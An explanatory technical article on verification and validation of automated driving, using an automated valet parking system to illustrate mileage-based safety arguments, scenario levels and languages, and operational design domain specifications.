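# Verification and validation management for automated driving: linking scenario databases, safety requirements and formal specifications

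## The problem, the parking example and the layers of a test platform

Verification and validation management for automated vehicles means deciding what a vehicle must do, where it may drive, which traffic situations to test it in and what counts as a failure, and then keeping these four decisions consistent. A new software version, a different kind of car park or an unexpected test result can force a change to any of them, and different people usually record them in different documents.

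The more of the driving a vehicle does, the more depends on this work. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that levels 0 to 2 are driver support, where a person drives and the car assists. At levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (hardware and software together) performs the complete driving task, which includes avoiding crashes under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A level 3 system may still need a person to take over. A level 4 system does not, but it operates only under stated conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). A level 5 system has no such restriction. The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the system drives.

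Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. ENABLE-S3's *Testing & Validation of Highly Automated Systems* (2019), the final summary of a European research project, describes the difference as building the thing right versus building the right thing. Suppose a parking car is required to brake for every pedestrian within a certain distance. Engineers verify this by putting pedestrians in front of the car and measuring the braking. The car could pass every run and later drive into a dog because nobody wrote a requirement about animals. Verification would then have succeeded and validation failed, and more runs with pedestrians would not have exposed the missing requirement.

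### Why distance driven cannot settle the matter

The obvious way to show that a vehicle is safe is to drive it a long way and count the accidents. Suppose that fatal accidents happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of driving d kilometres without one is then e^(−λd). A developer who has seen no fatal accident, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that the rate lies below λ, needs a distance that a vehicle with rate λ would survive without an accident at most 5% of the time:

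e^(−λd) ≤ 0.05, and therefore d ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on the architecture of self-driving cars, uses a rate of one death per 100 million miles (161 million kilometres) for human drivers in the United States. Three times that distance is about 480 million kilometres. The paper itself cites an earlier calculation of 275 million miles (roughly 440 million kilometres), which corresponds to a slightly higher rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 40 km/h day and night would need almost fourteen years to cover 480 million kilometres. *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems* (Neurohr and Möhlmann, 2022) puts the total length of paved streets in the United States at 4.3 million kilometres, so the cars would have to drive each street more than a hundred times.

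*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) cites a 2016 chapter by the German engineers Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner for a larger number, a minimum of 6.62 billion test kilometres "to guarantee" operation without a fatal accident. No finite distance can guarantee that. Wachenfeld and Winner took German motorways as their benchmark, with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, and assumed that the automated vehicle is twice as safe. Under the 3/λ rule, the developer would need about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident, and even this safer vehicle would have only a 22% chance of achieving that. Over 6.62 billion kilometres, ten times the benchmark distance, human drivers would cause ten fatal accidents on average and the automated vehicle five. The developer would then have a roughly even chance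 of demonstrating the difference at the 5% significance level.

The estimated distance varies widely with the benchmark. ENABLE-S3's summary quotes an earlier estimate by the same two engineers of more than 100 million kilometres. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), puts the distance for fatalities and injuries at millions and possibly billions of miles. For fatal accidents, even the lowest estimate would require a great deal of driving before a product launch.

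The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout the drive. This assumption fails with the first software update, because the rate λ applies only to the old version. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that testing must start over after even a single line of the planning software changes, since the change may have introduced a failure that the earlier kilometres could not have revealed. Those kilometres keep some value if the developer can argue, on grounds other than the distance driven, that the change did no harm.

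Some kilometres are also riskier than others. Driverless Future points out that interstate highways carried about a quarter of the miles driven in the United States in 2015 but only about 12% of the fatal accidents, so a fleet that tests on highways is driving the easier kilometres. It also makes the fair point that fatalities are a poor measure, because crashes and injuries are more frequent and so easier to measure. If injury crashes happened once per million kilometres, the rule would call for only 3 million kilometres, which a test fleet can manage. But a low rate of minor crashes is weak evidence about rare, severe ones, and the developer would still have to drive 3 million new kilometres after every update.

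Another objection is that the 3/λ rule assumes the developer knows nothing about the car except its mileage, and nobody builds a car that way. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among system-safety specialists, prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence already earned by careful engineering. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with Bayesian statistics, combining prior evidence with fatality-free miles to support a claim. It also finds that, in general, the more fatality-free miles a fleet had driven before a death, the more it must drive afterwards to restore the same confidence. (In the simpler calculation above, one fatal accident raises the necessary distance from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.) The contributor grants that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong, but defends the mileage calculation as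 a test of overoptimistic claims, because if the evidence is too weak even for an unchanging car, it is certainly too weak for one that changes. That seems the right use for it. In January 2026, when robotaxis were already carrying passengers in San Francisco, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) still treated the question as unsettled.

### From kilometres to scenarios

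The alternative is to choose the situations instead of waiting for them. A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over time. Engineers can run difficult scenarios, mostly in simulation, and repeat them after each software change. They can also leave out near-duplicates. In an example from Neurohr and Möhlmann, a tester learns almost the same thing from following a yellow car on a highway as from following a red one. However, the safety claim now also depends on the chosen scenarios covering what the vehicle will meet and on simulated drives resembling real ones closely enough. Neurohr and Möhlmann count both among the open problems.

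Much of the method comes from a family of publicly funded European projects. PEGASUS, which the German economics ministry funded from 2016 to 2019, aimed to define a standard procedure for testing automated vehicles in simulation, on test stands and in real traffic. ENABLE-S3 ran from May 2016 to May 2019 with 68 partners from 16 countries and a budget of €68 million. It applied scenario-based testing to ships, trains, aircraft, farm machines and medical devices as well as cars. In Germany, VVM (short for "VV Methods") then extended the PEGASUS method to urban traffic, while a sister project, SET Level, supplied the simulation architecture. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) lists VVM's aims as control of the test space, consistent interfaces, a shift to simulation and a safety argument that outsiders can follow. FOCETA, an EU project whose last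 reporting period ended in October 2023, grew out of ENABLE-S3 and turned to systems with machine-learned components. Its two use cases were the control of anaesthetic infusions and a car that parks itself.

### The valet parking system

In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone and authorises the system to take over. The car drives through the car park to its bay with no one on board, and comes to a pick-up zone when the driver requests it. Hasan Esen and Brian Hsuan-Cheng Liao, of the car-parts supplier Denso, developed this use case in FOCETA. They expect valet parking to be among the first level 4 systems on the market because the operator can map a car park in detail and close it off from public roads, and a slow car can reach a safe state by stopping. A car travelling at 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second) and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in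 about 0.4 seconds and 0.56 metres. Each tenth of a second of delay before the brakes act adds 28 centimetres.

Car parks are difficult in other ways, though, because pillars and parked vehicles block the view and people walk wherever they like. In Esen and Liao's scenario, two pedestrians step out from between parked cars while the ego vehicle is driving to its bay. The nearer pedestrian may hide the farther one from the car's cameras, and the farther one walks into the car's path. The safety goal is that, within the ODD, the ego vehicle does not collide with a pedestrian unless its speed is zero. The exception covers people who walk into a stopped car.

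A chain of components has to work for the car to stop in time:

- The object detector, a neural network, turns camera images into a list of objects with their positions.
- The planner computes a path through the car park from the map, the known obstacles and the destination, and then sets a target speed and steering angle along it.
- The emergency brake reads the object list and overrides those targets when somebody is in the way.
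- The trajectory tracker, the second learned component, follows the resulting targets and sends its commands to the vehicle, which in the simulator is a model of the car's dynamics.

The emergency brake acts on the object list, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian the detector misses, however well the brake itself works. To help isolate such faults, the simulator can also feed the true positions of all objects straight to the planner. If the car stops in time with the true positions but fails to stop with the detector's list, the fault lies in perception.

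Proving safety by distance driven would suit this system even less than it suits an ordinary car. If a parking trip is 200 metres long, 480 million kilometres amount to 2.4 billion trips, and in most of them no pedestrian would step out from behind another person.

### Three layers and what passes between them

Esen and Liao divide the test platform into layers. The top layer, V&V management, contains the safety concept (what must not happen, under which conditions, and which requirements prevent it), the ODD, the requirements and the scenario database. The middle layer, test management, selects the cases worth running, and the bottom layer, also called the test platform, runs them in simulation. The table lists what each part passes to the next.

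| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario descriptions and ODD | Scenario database | Initial concrete scenarios, with values from the ranges in the ODD |
| Written requirements | Requirement monitors | Requirement texts; findings of gaps and contradictions come back |
| Corrected requirements | Translation tools | Requirement texts, for conversion into a formal language such as Signal Temporal Logic (STL) |
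| Translation tools | Tests and run-time monitors | Formulas that a program can evaluate |
| Scenario database | Search for critical cases | Initial concrete scenarios |
| Search for critical cases | Simulator | Critical scenarios |
| Simulator | Search for critical cases | Results, which become a score for each run |
| Simulator | Requirements and ODD | Traces (positions, speeds and accelerations over time), from which a mining tool derives updates |
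| Run-time monitors | Developers | Records of abnormal behaviour |

In the top layer, the team first describes the hidden pedestrian scene in ordinary words, then adds numbers from the ODD, such as the car's speed and the lane's width, until a simulator can run it. In parallel, the team writes requirements for the components, such as that the brakes apply fully when the detector reports a pedestrian too close and too soon in the car's path. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's report on the EU research portal CORDIS, the formulas produced by the translation are used during development to determine whether a test run passed, and during operation a monitor evaluates them on the moving car.

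Test management starts from the stored scenarios and searches for worse ones. A program runs a scenario, scores the result (for example, by how close the car came to the pedestrian), and changes the inputs to get a worse outcome next time. This layer also tests single components before they go into the car. For the object detector, Esen and Liao replaced the usual training objective, which rewards accuracy, with one that also rewards safety. The new objective depends partly on how much of the true pedestrian the predicted box covers, since a box that cuts off an arm or a leg is more dangerous than one that is slightly too large. After ten rounds of fine-tuning on simulated images, the new detector made about as many accurate predictions as the conventional one and considerably fewer unsafe ones.

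The test platform combines a commercial driving simulator with the components of the parking system and a set of run-time monitors. One monitor, FuzzOD, estimates depth and motion from the camera images independently of the detector and raises a risk level when the two disagree. Esen and Liao tested it on the dog problem by placing animals, which were absent from the training images, in the simulated car park. The detector usually failed to recognise them, but FuzzOD raised the risk level and passed the signal to another component, which stopped the car. The developers can then collect images of animals and retrain the detector.

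Retraining is also a software change, so each such repair violates the assumption of unchanged software that proof by distance depends on. The scenario database has a clear advantage here, because a team can rerun stored scenarios on the new detector with little effort, whereas a test fleet would have to start accumulating distance again from zero.

The lower two layers follow ENABLE-S3's generic architecture, which separated test management from a test execution platform and had a third block for managing test data, such as measurements and scenarios. FOCETA's top layer adds the requirements and the ODD, so that each test is linked to the reason for it. Esen and Liao call the parking system a proof of concept. They report results for the detector and its monitor but no collision rate for the whole car. The CORDIS report describes full integration for one validation scenario, with five technologies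 for requirements, five for testing during design and five for monitoring or intervention at run time.

### The standards in outline

Four documents from ISO, the international standards body, are relevant to such a system. As of December 2026, ISO is revising or replacing all of them.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a camera that fails during the drive. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* dates the published edition to 2018, and the comment period on a working draft of the next edition closed in March 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* states that the standard does not cover nominal performance. This excludes the case where every part works as built and the car still fails to detect the second pedestrian.

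That case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which covers automation levels 1 to 5. It calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from incomplete specifications or from components that do not perform well enough. The 2022 edition is current, and work on a draft of the second edition began in July 2026. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) place the crucial gap for learned components in this area of safety. Such components work in open environments that are hard to analyse systematically, their training data partly replace a specification, and developers keep changing them. Bensalem and colleagues think the standards offer high-level principles but leave the concrete methods open to interpretation.

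Two newer documents partly fill the gap. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, appeared in April 2025 and gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of level 3 and level 4 systems, from design through testing to the period after release. ISO registered a new edition that December. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024 and concentrates on machine learning. It describes the properties of an AI component that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, and FOCETA contributed its parking system to the work on it. ISO is also preparing a standard in several parts, ISO 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain the general requirements, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026.

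## Scenarios at four levels of detail

### Scene, scenario and test case

A scene is a snapshot of traffic that includes the surroundings, everything that moves or could move, and the relations between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015) proposed these definitions, and ISO 21448 later adopted them with slightly different wording.

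A scene also includes what each participant can perceive. A simulator can have the complete scene, but a real car has only its own partial version. When one pedestrian in the car park blocks the car's view of another, the car's version contains only one of the two.

A test case is a scenario together with pass and fail criteria. Keeping the scenario and criteria separate lets a team reuse each without the other. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, published by ASAM, a standards association of the car industry, describes running one test case with several scenarios and one scenario with several test cases. For example, the scenario with the hidden pedestrian can be used in one test for contact and in another for whether the time to collision (the seconds left until contact if nobody changes speed or direction) ever falls below one second.

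A scenario used as a test also must not specify the outcome. Neurohr and Möhlmann's example is a highway scenario that ends when the ego vehicle hits an obstacle. This description can be used to find crashes in recorded drives, but it makes a poor test because a car that brakes in time no longer matches the scenario, so it can't be counted as passing.

### One situation, written four times

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, examined what each phase of the ISO 26262 development process needs from a scenario. No one notation suits every phase, so they proposed three levels. Functional scenarios use ordinary language, for experts who look for hazards. Logical scenarios give ranges of values, for engineers who write technical requirements. Concrete scenarios give a single value for every parameter, for use on a test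 bench. In 2021, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues added the abstract level, between the functional and the logical, in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*.

A functional scenario describes a scene in ordinary language. The parking scene can be described in one sentence: two pedestrians step out from between parked cars, and the nearer one hides the farther one, who walks into the car's path. Everyone on the team can read and discuss this description, but it doesn't specify how far apart the pedestrians are, how long one hides the other, or whether the nearer one keeps walking. Menzel and colleagues recommend agreeing on a vocabulary that suits the product. For example, a parking system needs terms for the building's layout but may not need any for the weather.

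An abstract scenario expresses the same situation as constraints that a program can read. Every course of events that satisfies all of them belongs to the scenario:

- The ego vehicle drives along a lane with parked cars beside it, at no more than 2.8 metres per second.
- Pedestrian A steps out from between the parked cars and stops at the edge of the lane.
- At the same time or later, pedestrian B steps out to the same edge, farther from the car than A.
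- At that moment A hides B from the car's camera.
- B then walks on into the car's path.

These constraints leave open which car park it is, which side the pedestrians come from, and how the car responds to them. A program can now check the constraints for contradictions or compare them with recorded drives, but somebody had to interpret the sentence to write them. For instance, Esen and Liao do not specify that A stops at the edge of the lane; that rule is one of several possible readings. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter in the manual of a scenario language, states that this step often depends on the user's experience or subjective interpretation.

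Mistakes can also go unnoticed at this step. In Neurohr and Möhlmann's highway example, the sentence gives the car's speed as below 100 km/h, while the formal version gives it as 100 km/h or more. ASAM's chapter paraphrases a constraint of "at least two lanes" as more than two. No program can catch such mistakes by itself as long as one of the two versions is plain prose.

A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, from which a concrete scenario takes a single value. In the table, the top speed and the minimum lane width come from the ODD that Esen and Liao wrote for the parking system, and the other limits are illustrative.

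| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle (v) | 1.0 to 2.8 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Width of the lane (w) | 3.0 to 5.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Distance from the car to A when A steps out (d) | 4.0 to 12.0 m | 5.5 m |
| Delay until B steps out (τ) | 0 to 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Distance between A and B along the lane (g) | 0.5 to 3.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Walking speed of B (u) | 0.5 to 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

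The concrete scenario is simple enough to work out by hand, and it gives results that can't be derived from the sentence or the constraints. When B steps out, the car has travelled 2.5 metres and is 3.0 metres from A and 3.5 metres from B. Without braking, it reaches B 1.4 seconds later. By then B has walked 1.4 metres into the 3-metre-wide lane and is almost at its middle. Braking at 7 metres per second squared stops the car within 0.45 metres, so the brakes have to act within about 1.2 seconds of B's first step.

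The step from constraints to ranges also loses something, because nothing in the six ranges makes A hide B. Suppose that the car drives in the middle of the lane, that its camera sits at the centre of its front, and that each pedestrian is half a metre wide. With all lengths in metres, A then covers the middle of B's body, at the moment B steps out, only if

d − vτ > (2w − 1)g.

The left side is the distance remaining between the car and A. The concrete scenario meets the condition, with 3.0 on the left and 2.5 on the right. But if a program draws each value independently and uniformly from its range, only about one draw in six meets it. In some of the draws that fail, the car has already passed A before B appears. The definition by Menzel and colleagues allows such numeric conditions between parameters. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues,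 2025), practitioners largely ignored that part of the definition, so the standard for writing logical scenarios omitted it.

Ranges are also a clumsy way to express alternatives. Neurohr and colleagues (2025) describe a country road on which three cars overtake a slow tractor while two cars come the other way. Their abstract scenario does not fix the order in which the three cars overtake (6 possibilities), their order afterwards (6 more) or how many oncoming cars each lets pass first (10). That makes 360 possible sequences of events before any speed or distance varies. The abstract scenario stays short because it does not list these alternatives, whereas a logical scenario would have to encode all of them.

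Sources disagree on whether abstract scenarios can express more than logical ones. ASAM holds that nobody can convert an abstract scenario into a finite set of logical ones, because the possible locations and speeds are endless. This reason is weak, since a single speed range in a logical scenario already contains infinitely many values. Neurohr and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that some abstract scenarios express more than any logical scenario can, but it needs a quantity that can flip between 0 and 1 at every instant. That seems to conflict with their own requirement that scenarios be piecewise continuous. They consider the two levels equally expressive for practical purposes, which is probably right; the levels differ in how much effort it takes to write a scenario.

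Some of the loss comes from oversight. *Finding Critical Scenarios*, a literature review, describes the paradox that a logical scenario contains more information than the functional scenario it is based on, yet covers fewer situations, because nobody identifies every factor that matters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) makes the same point about the ODD. The parking table has no row for A's height, though the sentence applies equally to a child, who would hide much less of B.

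### What a million runs would cover

With ten values for each of the six parameters, there are a million concrete scenarios. Testing one version of the software on all of them, at 30 seconds a run, would take one simulator about 347 days. A thousand simulators running in parallel could finish in a little over eight hours. Each further parameter with ten values multiplies the time by ten, so the same thousand simulators would need 35 days for eight parameters and nine and a half years for ten.

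Even the completed grid would miss a failure that occurs only between two neighbouring values of the distance d. Its ten values lie almost 0.9 metres apart, about twice the distance in which the car can stop from 2.5 metres per second. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than the ones it contained. Testers can instead concentrate their runs on the most likely values, but Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that this may discard the rare combinations that lead to accidents.

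Any conclusion about the untested points assumes smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the parameters changes the outcome only slightly. This is reasonable for braking distances but much less reasonable for the object detector, because a minor change in the input can make a learned classifier give a different answer (Neurohr et al., 2020). Detecting a pedestrian at 3.0 metres and at 3.9 metres is therefore only moderate evidence that the detector would also do so at 3.4 metres. Test management deals with both problems by searching the ranges for bad outcomes instead of stepping through them evenly.

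### Languages for scenarios

The best-known format is OpenSCENARIO, which the simulation company VIRES promoted in the PEGASUS and ENABLE-S3 projects and later handed to ASAM. It is now two separate standards. According to ASAM's *Backward compatibility*, the association maintained versions 1.x and 2.x in parallel and then renamed them to prevent confusion, because files in one format do not work in the other.

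OpenSCENARIO XML is the older line, and ASAM (2026) released its version 1.4.0 in May. Its files are imperative, meaning that they give instructions to start a certain action when a certain condition becomes true. For example, B starts walking at 1.0 metre per second one second after A has stepped out. This suits concrete scenarios and, since version 1.1, logical ones. ASAM's *Introduction* to the format excludes test verdicts from its scope, so pass criteria must be stored outside the XML file.

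The newer line, OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), reached version 2.2.0 in March 2026. It is mostly declarative, so the author writes constraints and a tool looks for values that satisfy them. ASAM (2026) intends it for large-scale testing and includes checks and coverage measures in the language, which brings it closer to describing whole test cases.

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language from university research. A Scenic program describes a distribution of scenes, and the tool draws from it at random. If a scene violates an extra condition, the tool rejects it and draws again. For the parking ranges, requiring that A hides B would make the tool reject about five in six draws, unless it can rule out some of the violating scenes beforehand.

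Traffic Sequence Charts are drawings that translate into logical formulas. In *TSC2CARLA*, Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues draw a scenario in which a car hides a cyclist at a junction, similar to the parking scenario. Their chart has three rows that apply at the same time. The top row begins with everyone in front of the junction and ends with everyone behind it, and a hatched box in between permits anything. The middle row requires the other car to hide the cyclist from the ego vehicle at one moment, and the bottom row holds the ego vehicle's speed at 12.5 metres per second. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, then produces concrete scenarios. The solver needs no simulator, so a team can reuse these scenarios on different systems.

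The table draws on the comparison in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (Molin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023). The last column draws mainly on Borchers and colleagues. A formal semantics is a mathematical rule that determines exactly which courses of events belong to a scenario. Without one, two tools can interpret the same file differently, with no rule to settle which interpretation is correct.

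| Language | Style | Tied to a particular map | Formal semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO XML | Imperative | Yes | Defines the file format only |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Mostly declarative | No | Partial |
| Scenic | Declarative for positions, imperative for behaviour | No | Full |
| Traffic Sequence Charts | Declarative | No | Full |

The "partial" rating for OpenSCENARIO DSL predates version 2.2.0, whose manual has a chapter on semantics. Molin, Esen and colleagues chose Scenic because it can express abstract scenarios flexibly and has an open-source test framework. XML would be enough for the six parking parameters alone, provided a separate program enforces the condition that A hides B.

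### Cases that strain the definitions

The concrete scenario in the parking table assumes that the car holds 2.5 metres per second until B appears. A cautious car would slow down as soon as it detected A. If it averaged only 1.5 metres per second over the one second before B stepped out, it would then be 4.0 metres from A instead of 3.0, and moving more slowly. The same file would then produce a much easier test. The author could instead have B step out when the car is 3.0 metres from A. But a car that stops 4 metres short of A would never trigger B, and the run would end without the event it was supposed to test.

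Ulbrich and colleagues describe a scenario as a single path through the tree of all possible futures. Neither version of the file determines a single path until a particular car has driven it. Neurohr and colleagues (2025) resolve this by dividing the concrete level in two, using terms from OpenSCENARIO DSL. An attribute-level concrete scenario fixes the starting scene and all the values before the run. A trajectory-level concrete scenario gives the state of every participant at every moment. For a given car and a given set of models for the other participants, an attribute-level scenario produces exactly one trajectory-level scenario, as long as all the models are deterministic. Tests have to start from an attribute-level scenario, because a fully scripted ego vehicle would leave nothing to test. Two software versions run on the same file may therefore face quite different events, and a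 better score for the newer one can mean that it avoided the difficult moment altogether.

Another difficulty is that a scenario description can omit parameters the simulator needs. Molin and colleagues simulated a car following another that brakes abruptly on a highway. Their description named a handful of quantities, but the simulator also needed values for more than 25 others, such as the weather, the exact starting positions and the vehicle model. Under the rule in ASAM's chapter, a concrete scenario missing even one value is a logical one. The last column of the parking table is therefore still logical, because it has no entry for the lighting, the pillars or the make of the car. The rule is strict, but it is right for anyone who wants to repeat a run. A tester can comply by storing the map, the vehicle model and the simulator's default settings along with the six values.

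The meaning of an omission depends on whether the scenario language is imperative or declarative. Borchers and colleagues explain that anything an imperative scenario leaves out is absent from the test, whereas a declarative scenario allows anything it does not exclude. A test built from the parking table therefore has no dog in it, while the five constraints permit one. But a tool can generate a dog only if its model of the world includes dogs, so declarative scenarios can still miss things that nobody thought of.

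Two different descriptions can also yield the same event. For example, "B steps out one second after A" and "B steps out when the car is 3.0 metres from A" produce identical runs if the car holds 2.5 metres per second, but not if it slows down. ASAM compares scenarios by the set of courses of events each permits, and one scenario is more concrete than another if its set lies inside the other's. By the same reasoning, two descriptions are equivalent if their sets are identical. Because the ego vehicle's behaviour affects what happens, two attribute-level files can be equivalent for one car but not for another.

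A recorded drive can also belong to several scenarios, for example "a pedestrian crosses the lane" and "one pedestrian hides another". A program can test the recording directly against the constraints of an abstract scenario. For a logical scenario, it must determine whether any parameter values would reproduce the recording. Neurohr and colleagues (2025) compare the hard cases to solving a non-linear partial differential equation. Teams that want to sort recorded drives or find duplicates among stored scenarios are therefore better off with abstract descriptions, even if every test they run starts from a table of numbers.

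## The operational design domain and its parameters

In the hidden-pedestrian scenario, the car's top speed and the lane's minimum width came from the parking system's operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU law on approving fully automated vehicles, covers valet parking and defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to operate. These can include places, weather, times of day, and the presence or absence of certain roads or traffic. Unlike a scenario, an ODD has no events. The parking system's ODD allows for pedestrians in the car park, while the scenario has one of them step out at a particular moment.

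### The world, the moment and the design

The ODD is easy to confuse with two similar terms. The operational domain covers all the real conditions where the car drives, including those it cannot handle. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. Suppose the open top deck of a car park ices over on some winter mornings. The icy deck is part of the operational domain all year, but it is outside the parking system's ODD. It is part of the current operational domain only on those mornings, when the car should not drive there.

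ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) adds the target operational domain, the conditions at the place where an operator wants to use the system. People mix these terms up in practice. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, lists the current and target domains as synonyms of the ODD. ISO is also inconsistent. It describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD, but two paragraphs later expects the ODD to contain the target domain. The difference matters to a garage operator, for example, because the car needs extra safety measures for any conditions in the garage that are outside the ODD.

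Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the terms as sets. Each attribute of the surroundings, such as the floor's surface or the lane's width, has a set D of possible values. The operational domain (OD) contains every combination of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

The current operational domain (COD) is the single combination that the car's sensors measure here and now. An ODD specification, Spec, is a formula built from comparisons such as "lane width ≥ 3 m", joined by "and" and "not". The ODD contains the combinations that make the formula true:

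ODD = {x ∈ OD : Spec(x) is true}.

A program monitors the ODD during a drive by repeatedly evaluating Spec(COD). For example, four surfaces (dry, wet, snowy, icy) and two traffic arrangements (one-way, two-way) make eight combinations, each with a continuous range of lane widths. If wet surfaces are acceptable, the parking ODD includes four of these combinations, with lanes at least 3 metres wide for one-way traffic and at least 5 metres wide for two-way traffic.

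Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but his grammar can already express them. "If traffic is two-way, the lane is at least 5 metres wide" means the same as "not (two-way and narrower than 5 metres)". A more serious gap is that the formula applies to a single instant, so it cannot express a condition such as "smoke for more than two seconds". It also does not account for measurement error. A lane measured as 3.05 metres wide, give or take 10 centimetres, may not meet a 3-metre minimum.

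### The parking system's entries

Esen and Liao wrote their ODD for car parks with mixed traffic and a drop-off zone. They took the top speed from the 10 km/h limit common in European car parks, and they cite Bavaria's garage regulation as an example of the laws that affect how car parks are built. The table gives the six entries they published. Their full list also covers lighting, weather, expected types of road user and pedestrian density.

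| Entry | Condition | Use in a logical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| ODD-01 | Dedicated entry and exit lanes exist | Fixed value: only maps that have them |
| ODD-02 | Bays are at least 5 m long and 2.3 m wide | Two ranges without an upper limit |
| ODD-03 | Lanes are at least 3 m wide for one-way traffic, otherwise 5 m | Range whose lower limit depends on the traffic |
| ODD-04 | Lanes are free of snow, ice and anything else that impairs road safety | Exclusion of those surfaces |
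| ODD-05 | The ego vehicle's speed is between −1 and 2.8 m/s | Range, with negative values for reversing |
| ODD-06 | The ego vehicle's acceleration is between −7 and 2 m/s² | Fixed limits in the vehicle model |

A program cannot sample evenly from a range with no upper limit, so the tester has to choose one, such as the 5.0 metres in the hidden-pedestrian scenario. That scenario's range of 3.0 to 5.0 metres is valid only for one-way lanes, because a two-way lane 4 metres wide is outside the ODD. Two-way traffic needs a separate logical scenario, with lane widths of 5 metres or more.

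ODD-04 is too vague for a program to check because it doesn't specify which conditions impair safety. Wet paint or spilled oil might do so. The team could instead derive a minimum friction coefficient from the car's braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared on a level floor requires a coefficient of at least 0.71. At 0.4, the car would need 1 metre to stop from full speed instead of 0.56. A garage operator can measure the friction coefficient, and a simulator can reproduce it.

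ODD-05 and ODD-06 raise a different problem because they limit the car's own behaviour. The safety goal rules out collisions with pedestrians only within the ODD. If a software fault makes the car drive at 3.5 metres per second and it hits someone, a literal reading puts the car outside its ODD, so the collision does not break the safety goal. Esen and Liao also require the emergency brake to slow the car by at least 7 metres per second squared, while ODD-06 puts the acceleration "within (−7 m/ss, 2 m/ss)". If the round brackets exclude the end values, as they do in mathematics, every full emergency stop takes the car out of its ODD. It would be better to treat both entries as requirements on the car, which testers check in the traces, and to let only outside conditions limit the safety goal.

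### Taxonomies and file formats

A taxonomy of attributes gives ODD writers a checklist. BSI, the British standards body, published an early one, *PAS 1883:2020* (Khastgir, 2020), in August 2020. It sorts attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and ISO 34503 kept these three groups. Scenery stays in place, though parts of it may move, as a lifting bridge does. In a car park it includes the pillars, bays and lanes. Environmental conditions include weather, lighting, particles in the air and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the ego vehicle. Snow belongs in two groups, since falling snow is weather and snow on the lane is a property of the drivable surface, which is part of the scenery. A roofed garage can have snow on the lane even when none falls there, because cars bring it in on their tyres.

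Shakeri rightly objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" because the lists of attributes describe the world rather than the limits of any one system. The distinction is useful because a garage operator can describe the building with the same attributes that the manufacturer uses for the ODD, then compare the two descriptions line by line.

The standards also set rules for how attributes combine. Khastgir gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only at 40 mph in rain. He also requires anyone who names a general attribute to cover everything listed under it, so an ODD that simply includes motorways covers motorways with or without active traffic management. ISO 34503 has since taken over the taxonomy, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying it. According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide adds attributes for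 types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users, and shows how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time.

ISO 34503 relies on structured sentences that people can read. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, which is meant for computers to read, on 3 April 2025 and still listed it as the current version a year later. OpenODD provides a common data model that can be written as YAML (a text format in which indentation shows how items are nested), as a spreadsheet or in OpenSCENARIO DSL. A team that chooses OpenSCENARIO DSL can write its scenarios and its ODD in one language.

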